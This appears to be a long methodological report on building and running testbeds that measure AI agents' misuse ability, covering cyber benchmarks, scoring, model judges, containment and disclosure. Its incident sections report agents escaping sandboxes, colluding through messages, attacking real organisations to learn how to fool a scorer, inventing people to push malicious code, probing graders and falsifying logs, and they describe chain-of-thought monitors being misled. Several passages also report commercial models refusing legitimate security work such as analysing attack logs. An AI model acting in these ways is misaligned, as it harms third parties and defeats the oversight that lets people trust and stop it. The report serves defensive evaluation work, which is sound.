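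The levels have become useful at different times. According to The Decoder, every current frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, so these tasks can now distinguish only between weaker models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts a year later. In early 2025, every model would have scored zero on a set of only expert tasks. The expert level is still rather small for measuring differences between the best models, because it has eight tasks, each worth 12.5 points of the level's score.

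Ranges also go out of date. Within weeks of publishing that result, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both of the institute's ranges. AISI expects that environments without defences will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the most capable models.

Builders can adjust the difficulty of an existing task by giving hints. AgentCyberRange has three hint levels. On the web tasks, the first level gives the agent only the application's address, the second adds the pages that contain flaws, and the third adds the type of each flaw. In the networks, the first level gives an entry point, the second adds a map, and the third adds details of specific weaknesses. With the fullest hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% in the networks.

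Tests with hints also showed that much of the agents' difficulty on the web tasks lay in finding the right page. Naming the vulnerable pages raised success by up to 22 percentage points, while naming the type of flaw added less. Consistent with this, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

AgentHarm also has easier and harder versions of its tasks. It turns 110 basic tasks into 440 by leaving out details to make a task harder or naming the first tool to make it easier. An analyst should not treat these as 440 independent tests. An agent that cannot work out how to order a forged passport from detailed instructions will probably fail the vaguer version too, so the four versions of a task provide less information than four unrelated tasks would.

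Testbed designers also face a trade-off between many simple tasks and a few elaborate ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues preferred simple tasks partly because they could write more of them and so detect smaller differences between models. They noted that the specialised agent benchmarks of the time had only about 10 to 30 tasks. A single range such as The Last Ones tests whether an agent can sustain a long attack, but it is only one network, and a model could do well or badly because of a peculiarity in the network's design. AISI runs narrow tasks alongside its ranges and treats the ranges as weaker evidence about the gap between models because there are fewer of them.

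### Contaminated tasks

A task is contaminated when a model has seen it, or its solution, during training. Capture-the-flag puzzles are especially vulnerable because players publish their solutions after a competition. Ghanem still found public puzzles useful because the players' solve times provide a free human baseline. AISI also commissioned its own puzzles, but had to find people to attempt them to get the same kind of baseline.

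Contamination usually favours newer models because their training data are more recent, so it can make a new model look more dangerous than it is. Testers can check for it by keeping some tasks private. Suppose an older model solves 35% of both the public and the private tasks, while a new one solves 60% of the public tasks and 40% of the private ones. The older model's equal scores suggest that the two sets are about equally hard, so the new model has probably seen some of the public answers. If so, its real lead is closer to the 5 points on the private tasks than to the 25 points on the public ones.

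AgentHarm held back 30% of its tasks for this purpose. It ran these private tasks only on its own deployment of the models, through a cloud service that did not pass the prompts to the developers. This is harder to arrange for a closed-weight model that only its developer hosts. The public tasks include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it, but this works only if developers search for the string.

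Using new flaws is another way to avoid the problem. Of the 110 vulnerabilities in AgentCyberRange's web applications, 56 were already public, 18 were previously unknown, and Liu and colleagues planted the other 36. They reported the unknown ones to the software's developers before using them. The training data of the models they tested could not have included solutions to the unknown or planted flaws. But they have since published the dataset, so later models may have been trained on it, which would make comparisons with earlier models unfair.

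Lee and Brumley used publicly known software flaws and tried to make memorised solutions useless. Their grader reruns every submission with a different memory layout, so an attack that contains an address copied from a write-up fails. Models can still use general techniques they remember, as a human specialist would. Lee and Brumley consider this legitimate and do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. Remembered techniques should count in a misuse test because they would also help a real attacker.

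### Scaffold and budget

Testers can run every model in the same plain scaffold, so that only the model differs, or run each model in the scaffold its developer built, which may be closer to what an attacker would use.

ExploitBench's main results come from a shared scaffold with no help during the run. In a separate set of runs, the software reminded agents to submit partial work, to wrap up when three-quarters of the budget was gone, and to continue if they stopped early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the third of ExploitBench's five levels on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, although failed connections to the model also ended more of its runs early. Including the reminders in the standard scaffold would have reversed the order of the two models. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, where it reached that level on 20 flaws at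 about a fifth of the cost.

The budget can limit turns, tokens, time or money. Lee and Brumley chose 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. They argue that a time limit would penalise models whose providers are slow that day, and that a money limit would penalise models with high prices. This is a good argument if the aim is to measure ability, but the amount of text that models wrote per turn varied about threefold, so some did far more reasoning within the same 300 turns. Attackers also care about money, so the cost is worth recording even if it does not end the run.

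AISI limits the number of tokens each model can use, which lets it plot how far the model gets as it uses more. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, so their scores are probably below what they could reach. In the joint testing exercise, by contrast, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes, probably because the tasks were short and the models weaker. It is sensible to try a few tasks at several limits first, then set the limit where the curve flattens, if the testers can afford that many tokens.

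AgentCyberRange's results depend on all of these choices. Liu and colleagues allowed 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network, with a two-hour limit on each. The table gives average success over three attempts without hints.

| Model | Scaffold | Web tasks | Network tasks | Average time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% | 85 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% | 92 minutes |
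| Qwen-3.7-Max | Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% | 90 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% | 81 minutes |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% | 111 minutes |
| Kimi-2.6 | Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% | 104 minutes |

GPT-5.5 clearly leads in the networks, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. Each row gives the result for a model together with its scaffold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. GLM-5.1's runs lasted 111 minutes on average, so the two-hour limit probably cut many of them short, and a faster provider might have raised its score. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 network trials, which the researchers excluded. Its 15.0% is therefore an estimate of how well it attacks when it doesn't refuse, and an ordinary criminal using the normal product would presumably do worse.

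### Scoring refusal, completion and progress

AgentHarm scores refusal and completion separately so that testers do not mistake an unwilling agent for an incapable one. On the forged-passport task, the grader checks whether the agent used the right tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address, and asked for the passport in the email. An agent that meets only some of these conditions gets partial credit. A separate judge reads all the agent's messages for refusals, because an agent may use several tools before it objects. Testers can then calculate how well the agent did on the tasks it did not refuse.

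Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart, in this case emailing a consulate to report a lost passport. A model that scores 70% on the harmless tasks and 20% on the harmful ones has most of the necessary skills but isn't using them on the harmful tasks. A model that scores 20% on both may just be bad at using tools. The scoring also reveals jailbreaks that make the model less capable, because an agent that agrees to everything but acts incoherently does not score high.

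Credit for partial progress makes hard tasks more informative. ExploitBench has 16 milestones in five levels. The agent has to reach the faulty code, make the program misbehave, gain some control over memory within V8's protective barrier, get past the barrier, and finally take control and run its own code. With the standard scaffold, all eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested scored zero on the last milestone, so that measure alone would not have distinguished them. But the number of flaws they could use to make the program misbehave ranged from 5 to 27. Partial scores can also give early warning, because a model that often gets past the fourth level may be close to completing an attack.

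Results at the lowest levels should be interpreted with care. The agent sees the patch, so it can find the faulty code mostly by reading, and some patches include a test that triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley treat the first level as a floor because nearly every model passes it.

Step counts on a range can be harder to interpret. Suppose two models average 16 of 32 steps. One may stop near step 16 every time, while the other finishes half its runs and gets nowhere in the rest. A criminal would much prefer the second model, so testers should report complete attacks and the spread of results as well as the average. Steps also come in sequence, so a model that gets stuck early never attempts later steps it might be able to complete. Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, was built to test attacks on industrial equipment. An early version of Mythos Preview failed it after getting stuck in the ordinary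 office network, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack the equipment. Testers could address this by starting some attempts from a later point.

Scores also depend on how testers combine repeated attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the AgentCyberRange web tasks in an average attempt, but 28.2% when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. ExploitBench's headline scores pool all the milestones a model reached in three attempts at a flaw. Pooling is suitable for estimating the most a patient attacker could achieve, but it overstates what to expect from a single attempt.

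### Automatic checks

A program can score many cyber tasks by checking the outcome of the agent's actions. To confirm that an agent can read a certain part of memory, ExploitBench's grader puts a random number there and checks whether the agent's attack returns it. The grader repeats the test three times with different numbers and gives credit only if the attack works every time. This rule excludes attacks that work by luck, but also real but unreliable attacks that a criminal might still find useful.

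Agents do try to get credit by other means. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions containing a fixed memory address, and the changing layout defeated them all. They also found 19 serious cases in which an agent tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges on the machine. None of the attempts earned credit, partly because Lee and Brumley had closed two loopholes they found in early prototypes.

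Liu and colleagues use a similar method for websites. If an agent claims it can read a database, the verifier checks whether the agent has obtained a random string the testers put there. It also checks that the agent attacked the page in question, since a site may have several flaws of the same type. On the internal networks, the verifier looks for marker files that the agent could write only after taking over the machine.

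A strict check like this can miss successes that its designers did not foresee. Some agents found real flaws that were not on AgentCyberRange's list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program. The researchers had to confirm these flaws by hand, and the main scores exclude them. An agent that found only such flaws would score zero, even though it had done what a real attacker wants.

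Automatic checks also limit a testbed to the software they were written for. ExploitBench's final test works only for V8, so a different browser engine would need a new one. Lee and Brumley compare ExploitBench with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. ExploitGym accepts any method of achieving code execution and uses a language model to judge whether the agent exploited the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley concede that ExploitGym is better for measuring how many flaws lead to some form of code execution.

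### Model judges

No program can test whether a fraudulent email would deceive its reader or whether a threatening message would frighten someone. Testers usually use a language model to score tasks like these. Scoring is therefore one reason the evidence on fraud and harassment is weaker than the evidence on cyber attacks.

The joint testing exercise's section on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages. Human raters and two model judges assessed whether the agents had behaved safely. On average, one judge disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. UK AISI concludes that such judges can give a rough indication of safety but cannot yet reliably replace people.

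It is possible to work out what errors of this size do to a comparison. Suppose that a judge overlooks a fraction *m* of real successes and wrongly credits a fraction *f* of failures. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the judge will report:

**Reported rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f**

When a judge has the same error rates for both models, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*), where *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. For example, if the true rates are 45% and 30%, with *m* = 15% and *f* = 25%, the reported rates are 52% and 43%, so a 15-point gap shrinks to 9 points. This judge would be wrong in about 21% of cases, slightly better than either judge in the exercise.

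The problem is worse if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose that two models each actually succeed 30% of the time, but one writes more convincing reports of its failures, so the judge counts 40% of its failures as successes instead of 25%. That model's measured success rate is then 53.5%, compared with 43% for the other, a gap of more than 10 points. More runs would not remove this error. To find it, testers have to have people rate a sample of runs from each model and compare the judge's error rates.

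*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to repeated persuasion, and the severity of what it produces when it complies. The paper compared the scores from its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with those of three experts, who agreed closely with one another. The judge ranked the results in roughly the same order as the experts (rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for severity), but on 100-point scales it scored resistance 23.8 points too high and severity 18.4 points too high. The first error made models look safer while they were resisting, and the second made them look more dangerous once they had complied. *FUSE* therefore uses the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A stronger judge might do better, since GPT-4o-mini is small and fairly old, but testers would need to check that too.

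AgentHarm checks most of the conditions with fixed rules and uses a model to judge only a narrow part, such as whether one email is plausible. A mistake by the model then changes one condition rather than the whole result. However, people have to write detailed rules for every task, which would be hard for a long, open-ended fraud.

### Logs and reusable parts

A log should record every message, every use of a tool, the tokens spent and the reason the run ended. Without that reason, analysts can mistake a technical fault for a lack of ability. CAGE, the software that runs AgentCyberRange, records whether a run ended in success, a timeout, a failed login or an exhausted budget. FUSE distinguishes an explicit refusal from an empty reply, which may come from a filter on the provider's servers. For one model, up to 78.6% of turns were empty. A tester who counted them all as refusals would have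 attributed the filter's effect to the model's training, though open-weight users would not have that filter.

Logs also show where agents go wrong. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no weaknesses, and that after breaking into a company's internal wiki they did not search it properly for passwords. A score alone would not have revealed these mistakes, which a better scaffold might fix. Ghanem points out that defenders can also study the logs to learn what an agent's attack looks like on a network.

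Some researchers make the parts of a testbed interchangeable so that they don't have to build everything from scratch for each study. CAGE has an adapter for each scaffold that translates the task and step limit into the form that scaffold expects. To test a new agent, a team writes one adapter without changing the environments or the verifier.

FUSE applies the idea to subjects. A team adds a subject by supplying a bank of knowledge questions, a set of scenarios, a set of harmful requests and a rubric for the judge. Each scenario describes a plausible work setting, a hidden harmful goal and a series of increasingly pointed requests. The rest of the system stays the same, so in principle a fraud specialist could add fraud without writing any software. Evidence that this works for agents is limited. Jin and colleagues used FUSE to test 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, but only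 in conversation. Their trial with tools covered only cyber attacks and three models, and the framework does not cover long autonomous runs.

A common format does not guarantee suitable content. Of the 3,773 questions in FUSE's chemistry and biology bank, only 304 concern specific hazards, and the rest test general science. Scoring the models on only those 304 questions left the ranking mostly unchanged, but a different model came first.

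### What a shared testbed should publish

Another team can repeat a run only if it has the items below. If some are too dangerous to post openly, the builders can share them with vetted researchers.

- **The environment**, as a finished image or complete build instructions, with the version and date of every component.
- **The tasks**, with the exact prompts, hints and tool descriptions, and a reference solution or other evidence that each task is solvable.
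- **The history of the tasks**, including when each became public and how many remain private.
- **The exact version of each model**, its provider, its settings and the state of its safeguards. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, according to UK AISI, compared with 3 of 10 for the version it had tested first. In the joint exercise, one model's accuracy fell as testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while another's hardly changed.
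- **The scaffold's code**, including any reminders or automatic retries.
- **The limits** on turns, tokens, time and money, and how much of each every run used.
- **The number of attempts** and the rule for combining them, along with the result of each attempt.
- **The scorer's code** and, if a model acts as judge, its name, its instructions and its rate of disagreement with human raters for each model under test.
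- **The treatment of refusals, crashes and timeouts**, with a count of each.
- **The complete logs**, including those of failed and excluded runs.

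## Containing the agents and sharing the testbed

An agent that can break into a realistic test network may be able to break into a real one, and testers tend to switch off the safeguards that would stop it, to measure its full ability. Before the first run, they have to decide how to keep the agent off the internet, what it may attack, which accounts and passwords it can use, who will watch it, how to stop it, and whom to tell if something goes wrong. In 2026, some of the best-resourced testers got several of these decisions wrong.

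### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 exploit tasks. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service that the sandboxes shared. This let them exchange messages and reach the internet, through which they attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

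The design of the test contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents had read ExploitGym's public paper and code, and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they reached it by the intended method. Most already had the correct answer through cheating. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check, and less to find answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

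After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The tests used environments from another company, Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so they did not need to break out of anything. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model took credentials from the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another run, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real machines.

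Other developers had the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta model exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes a case involving an OpenAI model. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Any shared testbed carries this risk, because a fault in it can affect everyone who uses it.

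UK AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

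Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of Sol's 35. The difference is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Leaks like this can also distort comparisons of ability, since a model may do better simply because its runs came later.

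Anthropic at first blamed these incidents almost entirely on careless configuration. In a later assessment, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and partly withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its original transcript and added stronger signs that its surroundings were real, its behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had originally stopped its attack after realising that the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Testers should therefore not rely on a model to notice that it has left the test.

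### Decisions to make before the first run

The safest default is a sandbox with no internet access. Anthropic now asks outside organisations to use one when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The sandbox may connect only to the model itself, and testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation. An open-weight model doesn't need even that connection, because testers can run it on hardware inside the isolated network, which is an advantage for a small research group without a security team.

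Agents still need software, and in both the OpenAI and AISI incidents the weak point was the setup for downloading it. Testers can install the tools beforehand or give each run its own copy of a software library. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker can download whatever turns out to be useful. AISI used to accept internet access in this kind of test as a reasonable risk. It now requires testers to justify that access each time and is building finer controls over what agents can reach.

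A sandbox can also fail. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a container in 18 scenarios. Each container sits inside a stronger sandbox in case an agent succeeds. Advanced models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios, and every successful escape used a publicly known flaw. OpenAI's agents used flaws that were not publicly known, so keeping software up to date is necessary but may not be enough. OpenAI is now adding layers of protection so that breaking into one service does not by itself give an agent internet access.

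Anthropic asks testers to have the model itself look for weaknesses first. The model inspects the configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A brief trial is not enough, because if an agent goes out of bounds in one run in 1,000, ten trial runs have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a 5,000-run evaluation would produce about five cases.

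The targets should be simulated, and their names should not belong to anyone. Some domain endings, such as .test, are reserved for this purpose, so nobody can register them. The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic recommends writing boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claiming there is no internet, which may be false. In its incidents, the false claim gave models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

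Testers should also confirm that every task has a solution within those boundaries. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that there was none. This probably made the behaviour worse but does not fully explain it, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Checking is harder for tasks at the limit of what anyone can do, because there may be no reference solution. For these, it makes sense to give the agent a way to stop and report that it is stuck. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

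Any password or account in the environment should work only there and expire when the run ends. Anthropic asks testers to keep the keys for accessing the model outside the sandbox, so that an agent cannot take them. Disposable credentials limit what an agent can do with the access it was given, but not what it can do with credentials it finds elsewhere. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with login details that users had exposed on the public internet.

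The runs also need live monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, such monitors can be misled. When Anthropic tried new ones on its old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. A rule that ends a run when it contacts an address outside the test network is a useful second check because it does not depend on the model's reasoning.

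The monitor should be able to stop the run by itself. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, which was quick for a human team, but the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Even that could be too slow, because the malicious software from Anthropic's test was online for only about an hour. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person.

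That person needs the authority to stop every run and to refuse a restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the service and let the evaluations resume. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

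These precautions delay research. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says the institute can now resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

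### Which parts to share

Publishing a whole testbed lets anyone check and repeat the work, but it may also give attackers working examples, and the tasks may end up in future models' training data. Its parts carry different risks, so it is usually best to share them separately.

| Part of the testbed | Who should have it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, logging software and harmless tasks | Anyone | Models may train on the tasks, so builders have to replace some of them |
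| Scorer code, without keys or answers | Anyone | Agents and developers can study how to satisfy it |
| Hard exploit tasks and their solutions | Vetted researchers | Few outsiders can repeat the results |
| Full logs of dangerous runs | Vetted researchers, perhaps only on site | Readers have to trust the reviewers' account |

Publishing a scorer's code lets outsiders find mistakes, such as a rule that rejects valid attacks. It can also help agents cheat, since they could work out correct answers from ExploitGym's public code. A better design, such as Lee and Brumley's check for fresh random numbers, remains secure even when everyone can read the code.

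AISI's approach to SandboxEscapeBench is a reasonable compromise for exploit tasks. AISI published scenarios based on known types of flaw and kept a private set for its own tests. Other researchers can run the public scenarios and check the method, but they have to trust AISI's results on the private ones. Liu and colleagues released all of AgentCyberRange, putting reproducibility first.

Builders can reduce the drawbacks of keeping tasks private by running other people's agents on them and returning only the scores. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and release the tasks once companies have fixed the flaws. Outsiders could then confirm that these were the original tasks and rerun the old comparisons. Vetting can also exclude critics if builders choose the reviewers, so a university or another third party could make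 that choice instead.

Full logs are the hardest part to share because they can contain working attack code, private tasks and information stolen from real victims. Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its incidents to protect the organisations involved, although it published one. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, work on its premises for six days in total and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers could state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. This arrangement is much better than a company summarising its own logs, though most readers still cannot check the analysis.

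Even a complete log may be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified parts of the record to show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases the researchers saw were small, but the agents were looking for ways to do more. Testers should record network traffic and commands from outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit them.

Each run also needs a record of its exact configuration. The SC Media commentary argues that a tester who discovers a fault months later should be able to tell a customer which runs it affected. Without such records, finding the affected runs can require a very large search. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. Its second review covered about 481 million transcripts, and automatic filters selected 9.2 million of them for a model to read. It found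 the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

### Legal protection for researchers

A misuse test can break a developer's terms of service, because the researcher deliberately asks for things that the terms forbid. The developer might close the account halfway through a study or threaten legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that fear of these consequences discourages good-faith research. It proposes that major developers offer a safe harbour consisting of two promises. The first is a legal promise not to sue researchers for good-faith safety research if they follow rules for disclosing what they find, and the second is a technical promise to protect their accounts from suspension.

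One problem with the proposal is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let independent bodies such as universities vouch for people, or review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. Both options would take work and be imperfect. In existing programmes, however, developers chose who got access, and Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because they include too few people and depend on the companies' interests.

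Since then, developers have mostly given more access to people they select. Anthropic and OpenAI have run bounty programmes that pay accepted participants to look for certain jailbreaks. Government testers such as AISI can switch off some safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Its first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay and with which it already runs a joint business group.

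That choice is hard to reconcile with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Embedded evaluators may learn far more than an outsider could, but embedding does not help a doctoral student who tests a model through an ordinary account. That student still needs a safe harbour or an open-weight model. Running an open-weight model on the student's own computer removes the risk of account suspension, although the model's licence may restrict its use.

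The 2026 incidents also show that a developer's promise cannot bind anyone else. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, that company can still complain to the police or sue. GitHub, a site for sharing software, confirmed that some of what AISI's agents did there had violated its terms. For an independent group without a government or a large company behind it, good containment is therefore legal protection as well as a safety measure.

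### Disclosing flaws

Agents in a misuse testbed may find new flaws in real software, as they did in ComfyUI during the AgentCyberRange tests. The usual practice in computer security is to tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a fix (90 days is a common limit), and then publish. Testers should agree on a disclosure plan before the first run, including who will write to the maker and who may see the flaw in the meantime. Until a fix is available, logs that contain the attack need the same protection as details of the flaw.

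Flaws in a model's safeguards need slightly different treatment. If the model is closed-weight, its developer can fix the flaw for all users, and delaying publication gives it time to do so. If the weights are public, telling the developer is still worthwhile because it can improve the next model, but existing copies stay vulnerable, so waiting 90 days will not make the working details safe to publish.

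When an agent enters a real system, the victim needs to know quickly. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Testers can save time by preparing a contact list in advance that includes a national cybersecurity agency, in case a victim does not reply.

Public reports are less reliable when they are written quickly. In its first account, published a week after its review began, Anthropic gave the wrong number of incidents and was too confident about what the models had believed. Waiting for the full analysis would have delayed the warning by weeks for other testers, some of whom were using environments from the same supplier. Publishing early and correcting the account later was better, but Anthropic should have presented its early explanation of the models' behaviour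 as provisional.

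## Giving each model an equal trial

A misuse test can measure a model's ability to do a harmful task with its safeguards off, or what an attacker would get from the model with its safeguards on. Both measurements are useful, but testers sometimes compare one for an open-weight model with the other for a closed-weight model.

Models with nearly equal ability can have very different safeguards. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Anthropic compared it with its own Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the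 same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the test.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

Suppose a closed-weight model completes 70% of tasks when it is willing to try, and an open-weight model completes 40%. If the closed model refuses nine tasks in ten and the scorer counts refusals as failures, its score is 7%, which makes it look less than a fifth as capable as the open model. That score is a fair estimate of what a careless criminal would get from the closed model, but it is far below the model's ability.

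Refusals are more likely to interrupt long tasks, since an agent with a 3% chance of refusing at each step will get through 32 steps without refusing only 38% of the time.

SaferAI, a non-profit, ran into this problem in 2026 when it compared GLM-5.2 with closed-weight models on cyber attacks and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI also concluded that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability, but it had no complete cyber score for Opus 4.7 to support that conclusion. The evaluation is better evidence of how often the models refuse, where the difference was very large, than of their ability in cyber attacks.

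Leaving out refused tasks can overstate a model's ability, because models may refuse the hardest tasks most often. For example, a model might succeed, when willing, on 80% of 50 easy tasks and 20% of 50 hard ones, for a true success rate of 50%. If it refuses 10 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, it will complete about 34 of the 100. Counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 34%, and leaving them out gives 34 out of 50, or 68%. Testers who cannot prevent refusals can at least report the possible range, which here runs from 34%, if the model would have failed every task it refused, to 84%, if it would have completed them all.

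Some refusals are also hard to detect. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested whether eight models could find 15 flaws that the maintainers of a small web application had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 found 6, fewer than two open-weight models and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found 11. The researchers were not sure why, but they suspected that hidden guardrails were interfering or that extra reasoning led the model to discard real findings. Testers could investigate such a result by giving the model equally difficult work unrelated to security. If its score recovers, guardrails become the more likely explanation.

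A high refusal rate also has drawbacks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, its staff asked a commercial model to analyse the attack logs, and it refused on safety grounds. They used GLM-5.2 instead, which also let them keep the logs on their own computers, as *when guardrails go wrong* describes. A test of safeguards therefore needs some legitimate security requests as well as malicious ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the best score.

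### Getting models without their safeguards

Government institutes can often avoid the problem because developers give them models with some safeguards disabled. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3, they ran the closed-weight American models without their system-level safeguards (the filters and monitors around a model), according to NIST. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so the institutes could compare the models' abilities directly.

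However, turning off the system-level safeguards does not remove the refusals that a model learned in training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much difference these refusals can make. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved defenders more capable or less restricted models. Its Blue tier removes the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, and its Red tier provides models that have additional security training and refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each option completed requests for help with advanced attack techniques.

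| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary, with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

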